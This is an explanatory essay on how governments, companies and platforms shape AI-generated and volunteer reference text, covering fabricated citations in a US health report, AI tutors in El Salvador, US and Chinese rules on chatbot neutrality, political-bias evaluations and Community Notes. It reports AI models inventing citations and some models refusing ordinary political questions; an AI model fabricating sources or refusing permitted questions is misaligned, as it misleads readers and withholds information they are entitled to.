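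The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, described the problems with the MAHA report's citations as "formatting issues" and declined to comment on whether AI had been used. A formatting error can break a link or garble a title, but it doesn't produce a citation that attributes a nonexistent paper to a real scientist. Language models often produce such citations. The Washington Post found that several of the report's citations appeared to be AI-generated, according to CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations*. AI use is the most likely explanation, though the government has not confirmed it.

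The White House put a corrected version of the report online the same day. It replaced two of the seven citations with real studies by the same authors and five with completely different works, according to *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (Kennard and Manto, 2025). If officials could find a different source for a claim within hours, they probably hadn't based the claim on the original citation.

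Dyer (2025) reports in *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report* that the corrections introduced new errors, and that several researchers whose real papers the report cited said their work didn't support its conclusions. This kind of error is harder to catch than a citation to a non-existent paper, because someone has to read the paper rather than do a quick search for it.

Georges Benjamin, the head of the American Public Health Association, said the report should be "junked" because nobody could believe what was in it. Seven false citations among hundreds don't make every claim in the report false, but readers can no longer trust the other citations on the usual assumption that somebody on the commission had read the sources.

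### Grok in El Salvador's schools

On December 11, 2025, xAI and the government of El Salvador announced what they called the world's first nationwide AI education programme. Over two years, it would bring Grok to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million students, with tutoring that followed the national curriculum and adapted to each child (xAI, 2025). Other countries have made similar deals. Singer (2026) describes a Microsoft agreement to supply AI tools and training to more than 200,000 students and teachers in the United Arab Emirates, and an OpenAI agreement covering 165,000 educators in Kazakhstan.

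The announcement promised "a focus on local contexts, safety, and human-centered impact" but listed no specific safeguards. It didn't say who would check the tutor's answers, whether outsiders could read the tutor's instructions, or how a parent could report a mistake. El Salvador has a national AI agency with supervisory powers, but as of August 2026 it had an Instagram profile and a Facebook page and no website, according to Morrison Foerster's *El Salvador* (2026).

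On September 5, 2026, President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador said that students in 171 public schools with AI tutors had scored about as well in reading, maths and science as the 2022 averages for Germany and Sweden. The test was PISA for Schools, a version of the international PISA assessment for individual schools. Minero (2026) notes in *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* that the World Bank, which also reported the results, cautioned that they did not describe the whole country.

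Two days later Bukele made much the same point, writing that the 1,198 students who took the test were not a representative sample because the government had picked schools with adequate buildings, internet connections and communities willing to take part. He added that the results couldn't be credited to the AI tutors alone, since the schools had also received teacher training and other support (Carranza, 2026, *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa*). Without comparable schools outside the pilot, it is impossible to say how much the tutors contributed.

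Grok's contribution is even harder to determine. Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026) reports that the scheme began in ten schools in 2024. The pilot in the 171 schools also seems to have started before the agreement with xAI. El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) names two other suppliers, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs. Musk nonetheless posted in August that Grok was "providing schooling in El Salvador".

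The national PISA results appeared on September 8. El Salvador in English's *El Salvador’s Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (2026) reports that scores rose by 12 points in science, three in maths and two in reading from 2022, a good result in a year when many countries declined. The results provide almost no evidence about the tutors, which had reached few schools by 2025. The programme has since expanded to more than 1,000 schools, and Bukele wants it in every public school within 18 months.

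None of these tests covers history or civics, where a slant would matter most. A wrong answer in arithmetic will sooner or later contradict the textbook or the teacher, but a pupil who asks whether Bukele's mass arrests of suspected gang members were justified has no answer key to check the reply against. Both organisations behind the tutor have an interest in that reply. In the December announcement, Bukele credited his country with "establishing the global standard in security", and xAI has changed its chatbot's instructions in ways that altered its political answers overnight. There is no evidence that either has slanted the tutor, but there seems to be no independent audit of its answers on such subjects.

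### A signature in place of a source

People normally take a judge's signature as a sign that the judge has considered the case, and a footnote in an official report as a sign that somebody has read the study. They rely on these signs because they can't repeat the work themselves. When a clerk pastes AI-generated text into a ruling, the ruling looks the same and has the same legal force, even though nobody has done that work. The public body has then given its authority to text whose author outsiders can't identify.

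Officials have long signed text that others drafted. Under most theories of authority, this is acceptable if the official remains accountable and has some reason to trust the drafter. A judge knows her clerk and can ask him where a quotation came from. She can also ask an AI tool such as Perplexity, but its answer may be as unreliable as the quotation.

The chance of catching an error depends heavily on who reads the text. In the American courts, opposing lawyers read it. The health report was public, so reporters could look up its footnotes. Normally only the child reads her exchange with a tutor, and she is there because she doesn't yet know the answer. A school system therefore has more reason than a court to check the material in advance.

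### Disclosed and checked use

Public bodies can use AI more openly than this. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence in Action in Latin America’s Schools* (2026) describes an AI maths tutor and careers adviser that has reached about 4,500 final-year students in 85 public schools in Lima, Peru, since March. The Bank says it designed the work so that other governments could adapt it. It also names the partners in its wider schools programme, including Anthropic, Microsoft and the education company uDocz, so parents and journalists at least know whom to ask. But the figures don't show whether the tutor's answers were right or whether anyone learned more.

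A school system can test whether an AI tutor helps students learn. Lopez and Pineda (2026), in *Improving Student Outcomes through Adaptive Learning Platforms*, report an experiment in the Dominican Republic and conclude that adaptive software can improve learning at scale when teachers make it part of their lessons. Students used the software less in classes that also had tutoring, a side effect that a pilot without a comparison group could have missed. Because the software adjusts exercises to the student rather than generating explanations, the experiment shows how to evaluate an AI tutor but not whether generated explanations work.

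The Irish experiment is the best-documented example of checking reference text. Supervised students wrote accurate summaries of important decisions that the public could previously find only in court judgments and legal databases, and courts seem to have used them. Thompson and colleagues propose funding experts, such as bar associations or the courts, to improve such articles, and compare high-quality information to a high-quality road. A language model could draft the summaries cheaply, but Wikipedia's current rules would keep those drafts out of its articles, so a court would have to publish them on its own website. The court could name the responsible lawyer on each summary, link to the judgment and keep a public list of corrections. The main expense would be paying lawyers to read every judgment and check the draft against it.

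## Governments that demand or define neutrality

Public bodies that rely on reference text written by others also have some power over those writers. A legislature can demand their records, a department can refuse to buy their product, and a regulator can keep their service off the market. Officials in the United States and China have used these powers on Wikipedia and language models. Volunteers and companies can refuse much more easily in some cases than in others.

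### Congress asks who the editors are

On August 27, 2025, House Oversight Committee chairman James Comer and subcommittee chairwoman Nancy Mace, both Republicans, wrote to the chief executive of the Wikimedia Foundation. Their letter requested six sets of records, dating back to January 2023, and set a two-week deadline (House Oversight Committee, 2025). Several requests were fairly routine, such as those for Wikipedia's neutrality policies and any analysis of bias about Israel. The fourth was for "identifying and unique characteristics of accounts", including names and IP addresses, for editors whom Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee had acted against. An IP address identifies an internet connection and can lead to a person's home or employer.

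Comer and Mace relied mainly on two reports. The ADL alleged coordinated anti-Israel editing, and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, described a pro-Kremlin network that was getting its material into Wikipedia and into news sites that AI companies use for training. The second report is the better reason for an inquiry, because a hostile state can pay staff to outlast volunteers in a long dispute, and the material they insert may reappear in a chatbot's answer. The committee also stressed in *Comer and Mace Investigate Efforts to Manipulate Information on Wikipedia* (2025) that the efforts it was investigating broke Wikipedia's own rules.

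Concern about the encyclopedia was bipartisan. Earlier in 2025, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat, and other members of Congress had sent the foundation questions about foreign interference and bias. Their letter, published by her office, called the Arbitration Committee's ban on eight editors "a welcome first step".

Critics of the August letter object mostly to its request for editors' identities. The Jerusalem Post, which has often criticised Wikipedia's coverage of Israel, noted that the committee was in effect asking for individuals' personal information. The request covered every editor the arbitrators had disciplined since 2023, on any subject, whether or not the editor had a foreign connection. The committee said it was interested in people at academic institutions "subsidized by U.S. taxpayer dollars" who try to influence public opinion (The Signpost, 2025). But academics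 who do this are normally exercising their right to free speech, and breaking a website's rules isn't a crime.

American courts have protected anonymity in comparable cases. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to disclose its members' names, because exposure would frighten people out of joining. In *Gibson v. Florida Legislative Investigation Committee* (1963), it required a legislature seeking such information to show that the information was substantially related to a compelling public interest. A list of everyone Wikipedia has disciplined is poorly suited to an inquiry into foreign states, since it contains people volunteers have already caught and omits any agents they have missed. Demanding the list could also weaken the discipline the committee said it wanted, because an arbitrator may hesitate to sanction someone if doing so could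 put that person's name in front of Congress.

The letter was a request, although the committee has the power to issue a subpoena. The foundation confirmed that it was reviewing the request, according to a CNN report carried by NBC Palm Springs (2025). It couldn't have supplied everything the committee requested, because editors don't have to give their real names and the foundation normally keeps registered users' IP addresses for no more than 90 days.

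Other officials put pressure on Wikipedia that year. In April, Ed Martin, then the interim US attorney in Washington, questioned the foundation's tax-exempt status, and in October Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the foundation about left-wing bias. None of these letters ordered a change to an article, but an editor deciding whether to revise a page about Gaza may reasonably take them into account.

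### The order on "woke AI"

The US government has used its position as a customer to demand neutrality in language models. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It allows agencies to buy only models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The first is *truth-seeking*. Models must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must also prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

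The second is *ideological neutrality*. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless these judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

The last sentence is narrower than the order's title suggests. It permits a slant that the user asks for, and apparently one that the developer discloses, since vendors can comply by publishing their standing instructions or test results. The ban on intentional encoding also doesn't cover unintended bias, though an untruthful answer would still violate the first principle.

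The order's opening section is much more partisan. It calls DEI "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies. One of its examples is an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. This matches an episode in February 2024, when Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after it had produced racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers. Those images were inaccurate, and a government that wanted pictures for a history exhibition would have been right to reject them. But the section also counts "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI, and these are ideas that scholars debate rather than errors of fact.

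### From principles to contract terms

On December 11, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, issued instructions for applying the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats both principles almost word for word but drops "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model was built and tested (a "model card" or similar document), guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

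An agency that wants more assurance, for example because the public will use the chatbot, can ask for further information, including the model's standing instructions, what its filters block, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. Vendors may also have to disclose any training done abroad and any changes made to comply with another government's rules. Agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model.

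The contract must treat the relevant requirements as material to payment, so that an agency can terminate it if the vendor refuses to fix a violation. Under the executive order, a vendor that has had a reasonable time to fix the violation must then pay to remove the system. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

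The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, had more trouble turning the principles into a clause. Its March 2026 draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance. The June draft removed that qualifier and required them to "ensure" it, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The June draft also allowed the government to test a model without warning, using its own benchmarks. The government had to reveal the benchmarks only if it relied on the results to take action against the contractor. Secrecy makes a test harder to game, but a company could then find out what counted as ideological only after failing.

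Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). GSA issued a considerably milder final clause at the end of September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause no longer bans embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users ask for facts. The clause caps the vendor's liability for removal costs at 25% of the order's value.

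The government kept the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend a model at any time. Contractors must also report within seven days any change that materially increases bias in the output. The clause could be used immediately and was due to become mandatory on October 19, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The executive order behind the clause remains in effect, and the OMB memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

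### The buyer's case and the objection to it

Like any large customer, a government can set specifications for what it buys. A department buying a chatbot to explain veterans' benefits can reasonably require accurate answers without political asides, as it would from a clerk. The chatbot's answers also go out in the government's name, which gives the government a stronger claim to decide their wording than it has to decide an encyclopedia's. The order makes this argument and adds that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work when companies sell them to private customers.

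The order is hard to apply because someone has to decide which answers are ideological. Suppose a user asks a federal housing chatbot why Black Americans are less likely to own their homes. An accurate answer would probably mention that from the 1930s federal agencies marked Black neighbourhoods as bad risks for mortgages, which historians often cite as an example of systemic racism. The order's first principle requires the answer to include this history, but an official who had read the opening section might object to the term "systemic racism", or to putting the history first.

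Critics of the final GSA clause still see this problem. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". She worries that the phrase could be code for refusing to work with companies whose content officials dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an administration with an agenda could still pressure a vendor, but considers the final text much less dangerous than the drafts. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to the principles with "Hallelujah", and considers the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable.

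The next administration could use the same power to label scepticism about DEI as dogma instead. A clause that requires accuracy and disclosure of uncertainty is safer under either party than one that lists forbidden concepts, and in that respect the drafting process worked.

### China's rule for public chatbots

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They don't apply to companies or laboratories that don't offer their models to the public there. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "core socialist values", a Communist Party list that includes patriotism, harmony, democracy and the rule of law. It also bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the country's image or promotes terrorism, as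 well as obscenity and false information.

In China, AI services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register with the authorities. A February 2024 technical standard sets out how to test them. The provider needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, covering subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, and the model may refuse at most 5% of these. The model therefore has to give acceptable answers to many political questions instead of refusing them.

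The Measures also require providers to improve accuracy and handle users' complaints, which gives Chinese users a formal way to contest answers. But a user who complains that an answer about Tiananmen Square omits the killings of 1989 is asking the provider for content that officials would treat as forbidden.

In a PNAS Nexus study, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused roughly a third of them, compared with under 3% for OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama. The Chinese models' answers also tended to be shorter and less accurate. Pan and Xu can't fully separate the effect of regulation from that of training on a censored Chinese internet. Readers get much the same answers either way, but the cause matters to anyone trying to remove the slant.

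The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The centre chose the narratives and was testing a rival country's product, so its figure deserves more caution than Pan and Xu's, but the two findings are consistent. Companies have since replaced the models tested in both studies, and the rates for current models could be quite different.

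### What a company can refuse

Legally, the American order is a condition for selling models to the federal government. A company that dislikes it can decline federal contracts and keep offering the same chatbot to everyone else. A Chinese provider that refuses to comply with Article 4 can't lawfully offer its chatbot to the public in mainland China, and officials can order it to correct or suspend the service. Article 4 therefore determines which answers people there can lawfully get from a domestic service.

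American courts also limit the conditions a government can attach to its funding. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving AIDS funding adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its own programme paid for but couldn't use the funding to control what the groups said outside the programme.

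That line is hard to draw for a language model. A vendor can write separate standing instructions for a federal agency, but training a separate model just for the government would be very expensive. The executive order applies to how models are "developed", and the GSA clause to how contractors "design, train, and configure" them. A company that changes its training to satisfy the federal government will probably change the answers everyone gets.

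The government's demands may also influence AI companies outside their contracts. When Anthropic published a test of political bias in November 2025, Fortune (2025) linked it to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". The timing doesn't prove a connection, because Anthropic had been training its models to be even-handed since early 2024 and reporting on political bias since February 2025, months before the order. But the OMB memo, issued a month after Anthropic's test, gave "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of the evidence a vendor might supply, so a company can use a test it designed for its own purposes to support its case for a federal contract.

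### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, from "liberal charged" through neutral to "conservative charged". Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
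- presenting a political opinion as its own
- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- refusing without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

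OpenAI's models did well on neutral questions and worse on charged ones, especially liberal ones. However, the charged liberal and conservative questions differ in more than their politics. On immigration, the liberal question includes the accusation that the country is funding "racist border militarization" while children die, and the conservative question is why the military isn't defending the border against an invasion. If the liberal questions are more provocative, the difference in performance could come from the questions rather than the models.

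OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most people aren't asking about politics, so the figure is a poor measure of how often those who are get biased answers. ChatGPT was handling 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, and 0.01% of that would be 250,000 answers a day.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports results on 1,350 pairs of mirrored political requests, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as writing an essay or telling a joke. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 Maverick on 66%.

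The Claude models had standing instructions that asked for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Gemini still came first, so this difference can't explain the whole ranking, but it may have lowered GPT-5's score by a few points. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can make a noticeable difference.

Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two graders agreed on 92% of the pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But most pairs pass, so two graders would often agree by chance. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The 92% and the kappa together imply that the graders would have agreed on about 82% of the pairs by chance.

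The graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

### One pair of prompts, scored

In a hypothetical case, one user asks a model to argue for raising the federal minimum wage, and another asks it to argue against raising it. The model writes an essay for each.

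The grader reads both essays and decides whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. For essays like these, it is supposed to consider evidence and persuasiveness. Anthropic records the probability that the grader assigns to each verdict. If the probabilities are 0.24, 0.05 and 0.71, the pair counts as even-handed because the probability of "similarly helpful" is above 0.5. The pair would count the same if that probability were 0.51, but would not count as even-handed if it were 0.49.

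The grader then rates each essay separately for refusal and for how far it acknowledges the other side. The scale for acknowledgement runs from 1 (a confident, one-sided argument) to 5 (mostly hedging), and Anthropic adds the probabilities of a 4 and a 5. Suppose this gives 0.10 for the essay in favour of a rise and 0.80 for the essay against. The average is 0.45, which is below 0.5, so the pair counts as not presenting opposing perspectives. Yet the model has argued confidently for one user and hedged for the other. The main verdict might reflect this difference, but in this example it doesn't.

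Anthropic grades every pair and reports the percentage that passed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, which means about 1,269 of the 1,350 pairs passed and about 81 failed.

### What a symmetric score cannot detect

The score would be 94% whether those 81 failures were split evenly between left and right or all favoured the same side. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone who reruns the test can count the failures by direction. A developer that reports an even-handedness score ought to include that count.

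Symmetry can also conflict with accuracy. A model that writes equally persuasive essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism misleads one of its two users. A model that gave strong evidence against the claim and acknowledged that there is little for it would be more truthful but could fail a symmetry test. Two essays that relied on invented studies of similar quality could pass. Two polite refusals also count as "similarly helpful", so a Chinese model that declined to discuss Tiananmen from any angle might look even-handed unless evaluators also checked its refusal rate.

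Whoever writes the paired prompts decides which sides are compared. Anthropic's topics come mainly from American politics, where two parties make mirrored prompts easy to write. In the Dutch election test, the chatbots neglected the parties in the middle, which pairs from the left and right wouldn't have revealed. A similar problem affects quizzes that place models on a political map, according to a contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, who asks whether a future model that landed exactly in the centre would be neutral or biased towards centrism. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* takes the second view, since moderate opinions are political positions too.

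Many questions people ask a reference work have no opposing version. A student who asks what happened in the Seattle General Strike wants an account of it, not a case for or against it. The GPT-4o summary that moved readers slightly to the left answered that kind of request. OpenAI's neutral questions come closer to testing such answers, because its grader checks for one-sided coverage. But OpenAI excluded answers that use web search, so its test doesn't measure any bias in the choice of sources. Anthropic's test covers only single replies to short prompts, not long conversations.

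The scores also apply only to the setup that was tested. Anthropic notes that businesses building on its models don't have to follow its standards of even-handedness and can configure Claude to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. An agency that buys a chatbot from such a business would need to test that chatbot rather than rely on a score for Claude's own website.

Both companies use language models as graders, with the same risk of shared blind spots as when researchers used them to judge encyclopedias. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposes relying on people instead. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025), he defines an answer as neutral if people on opposing sides of an issue approve of it equally, and as much as possible. This would test whether the people an answer is meant for see it as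 even-handed, though they might also approve equally of a wrong answer.

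## Community Notes and the test of agreement between opposed groups

Stray's test of neutrality, equal approval from opposing sides, is hard to apply unless somebody can identify the sides and measure their approval. Community Notes, which X has run since January 2021, when the company was still Twitter and the system was called Birdwatch, is an attempt to do both. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, usually with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note under the post only if "enough contributors from different points of view" rate it helpful. A formula decides this from the ratings, and nobody weighs the arguments as an editor does when closing a dispute on Wikipedia.

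### How the formula finds agreement

Stefan Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter published the method, a *bridging algorithm*, in *Birdwatch* (2022). The current version counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating as follows:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, iᵤ is how generous the rater tends to be, and iₙ is how helpful raters in general find the note. The rater and the note each have a *viewpoint factor*, fᵤ and fₙ. The product of these factors raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs.

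The program adjusts all the terms until its predictions fit the ratings as closely as possible, without being given the raters' politics. Raters who keep approving of the same notes end up with similar factors, and in practice these factors correspond to political leaning. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that negative factors go with left-leaning rating habits and positive factors with right-leaning ones.

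When only one side likes a note, the viewpoint product can account for its support, and iₙ stays low. When both sides like it, the program has to raise iₙ, because any factor that raises the prediction for one side lowers it for the other. A high iₙ therefore indicates approval that the raters' viewpoints don't explain, and X uses it as the note's score. The standard display threshold in X's documentation has long been 0.40, although other checks can still keep a note from being shown.

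Suppose μ is 0.3, every rater has average generosity (iᵤ = 0), left-leaning raters have a factor of −1, and right-leaning raters have a factor of +1. Ten people rate a note that mocks a senator while correcting him, and ten rate a note that only gives the correct figure.

| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the left | 8 of 8 | 4 of 5 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the right | 0 of 2 | 4 of 5 |
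| Overall share "helpful" | 80% | 80% |
| Viewpoint factor, fₙ | −0.5 | 0 |
| Score, iₙ | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For the partisan note, the left's ratings give 0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 1 and the right's give 0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 0, so iₙ = 0.2 and fₙ = −0.5. For the bridging note, both sides average 0.8, so fₙ = 0 and iₙ = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. A majority vote would treat the two notes alike, but only the bridging note has an iₙ above 0.40.

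The real calculation estimates all these terms together from millions of ratings, with a penalty that pulls each of them towards zero. The penalty is five times as heavy on iₙ as on the viewpoint factors, so the program attributes ratings to viewpoint wherever it can. Li and Bakker point out that the penalty stays fixed while the evidence to offset it grows with each rating. If the penalty in the example had the weight of two extra ratings, the bridging note would score 10 × 0.5 ÷ 12 = 0.42 after ten ratings, but only 5 × 0.5 ÷ 7 = 0.36 after five with the same average. A good note that few people rate will therefore fail. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the system at SpaceXAI, the company behind both X and Grok, put the effective minimum at ten ratings in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026).

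### AI writers and human raters

On July 1, 2025, X announced that anybody could build an AI note writer, describing the arrangement as "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge" (quoted in The Week, 2025). X accepted the first AI writer that September. People still rate the notes, and raters see a label on those written by AI. Ordinary readers see the label only if they open the note's details. The AI writers work from lists of posts on which users have requested a note or asked Grok whether the post is true.

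To be admitted, an AI writer has to pass three tests on its 50 latest trial notes. At least 95% must have working links and at least 98% must be free of abuse. A classifier also predicts whether raters will think the notes address the post's claim without adding opinions. X doesn't test whether the notes are true, which it leaves to the raters. Once admitted, writers with better records can submit more notes, up to 500 a day.

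The free-market R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that AI wrote 7.4% of notes between September 2025 and March 2026, and 13.9% of those that appeared under posts. By June, according to Miller and colleagues, SpaceXAI's Community Writer alone wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that appeared. The number of notes appearing each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived.

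Studies differ on whether AI notes appear more often than human ones. In R Street's data, 18.0% of AI notes appeared, compared with 8.9% of human notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap in the months to May, 14.1% against 9.0%. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026, and about 13% of its notes appeared, compared with 18% of the human notes on the same posts.

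The choice of posts probably explains much of this. Human notes did twice as well on the posts that Li and Bakker's system picked as they did overall. AI writers start from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about anything, including posts that hardly anyone will see. The AI lead in the broader comparisons may therefore come more from which posts the AI writers cover than from how well they write.

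Li and Bakker's comparison is biased in the other direction. Their system had to wait for users to flag a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, about two-thirds of the human notes came first. The AI notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, which would have lowered the AI notes' scores. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, 0.21 to 0.18.

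Li and Bakker say their AI notes got better ratings than human notes across the political spectrum, but in one of their models the advantage was uneven. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

The AI lead also seems to have shrunk as output grew. In June, the Community Writer got a note displayed on 7.9% to 10.5% of the posts for which it submitted one, depending on which list the post came from. That is close to the rate for human notes in the earlier studies, though those studies counted notes rather than posts. The Community Writer still used raters' time much more efficiently, producing 52% of the displayed notes with 22% of all ratings. It saves ratings partly by deleting notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three.

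Raters' main complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need one. They gave this as a reason in about half of the "not helpful" ratings in R Street's data. For example, one note correctly identified the origin of a meme character, but the post was only making a joke.

### Accuracy, speed and trust

The best-known figure on accuracy comes from Matthew Allen and colleagues, who found in 2024 that 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. That is impressive, but there are plenty of authoritative sources on vaccines, and all the notes predate the AI writers. There seems to be no comparable figure for AI-written notes on politics.

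Notes also slow the spread of misleading posts. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared and another that found an average reduction in spread of 62%. But a note can't undo earlier reposts. In R Street's data, raters took about six hours to reach a verdict on the median note, and nearly two days on a tenth of notes. They took about as long over AI notes as over human ones. The Community Writer gains time by writing sooner, and was first on 60% of the posts where it competed with another writer.

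Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues (2024) found that people trusted a note more than a generic warning that a post was misleading. Because a note explains what is wrong and a generic warning doesn't, the finding is better evidence for giving reasons than for having volunteers write them.

Volunteer and AI note writers both depend on professional journalists and fact-checkers. R Street found that AI notes typically cited news agencies, broadcasters and fact-checkers such as Reuters, the BBC and Snopes. Meta ended its partnership with professional fact-checkers in the United States when it adopted its own version of Community Notes. If fact-checkers lose income from Meta and publish less, note writers will have fewer sources to cite.

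### The notes that never appear

Fortune (2025) reports a study of all 1.76 million notes in X's published data up to March 2025, more than 90% of which were never shown to the public. A system that displayed most of its drafts would be worse, because some notes do not deserve to be shown and others duplicate one that already has been. Critics often treat the 90% figure as a failure rate, but it includes both kinds of note.

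Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict had fewer than ten ratings. More raters, or fewer pointless notes, might help some of these reach one. The other 46% had at least ten ratings but still hadn't reached the required agreement, so extra raters would often only confirm the disagreement.

A better measure of coverage is how many misleading posts go without a note. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) reports that notes covered 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. A single site's list can't establish the overall rate, and volunteers may have caught posts that the professionals missed. Even so, 3% is very low for a program that replaced professional fact-checking. After the November midterms, Mantzarlis (2026) found in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but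 weren’t always fact checks* that notes on Meta's platforms had reached politicians' posts but didn't always check a fact.

### When the two sides don't agree on a fact

Agreement between opponents is evidence that a note is fair, because each side has a motive to reject the other's spin, but it is weaker evidence that the note is true. Left and right can share a mistake, and a correct note will fail the test if one side refuses to believe it. For example, a note correcting the claim that the 2020 election was stolen needs approval from right-leaning raters, some of whom believe the claim.

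In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) argue that this weakness follows from the design. Figures from R Street are consistent with their argument. They show that 5.7% of human-written notes on politics appeared, compared with 8.9% of human-written notes on all subjects. Of AI-written notes on politics, 15.8% appeared, perhaps because they use calmer language or because their developers chose posts on which agreement was easier to reach.

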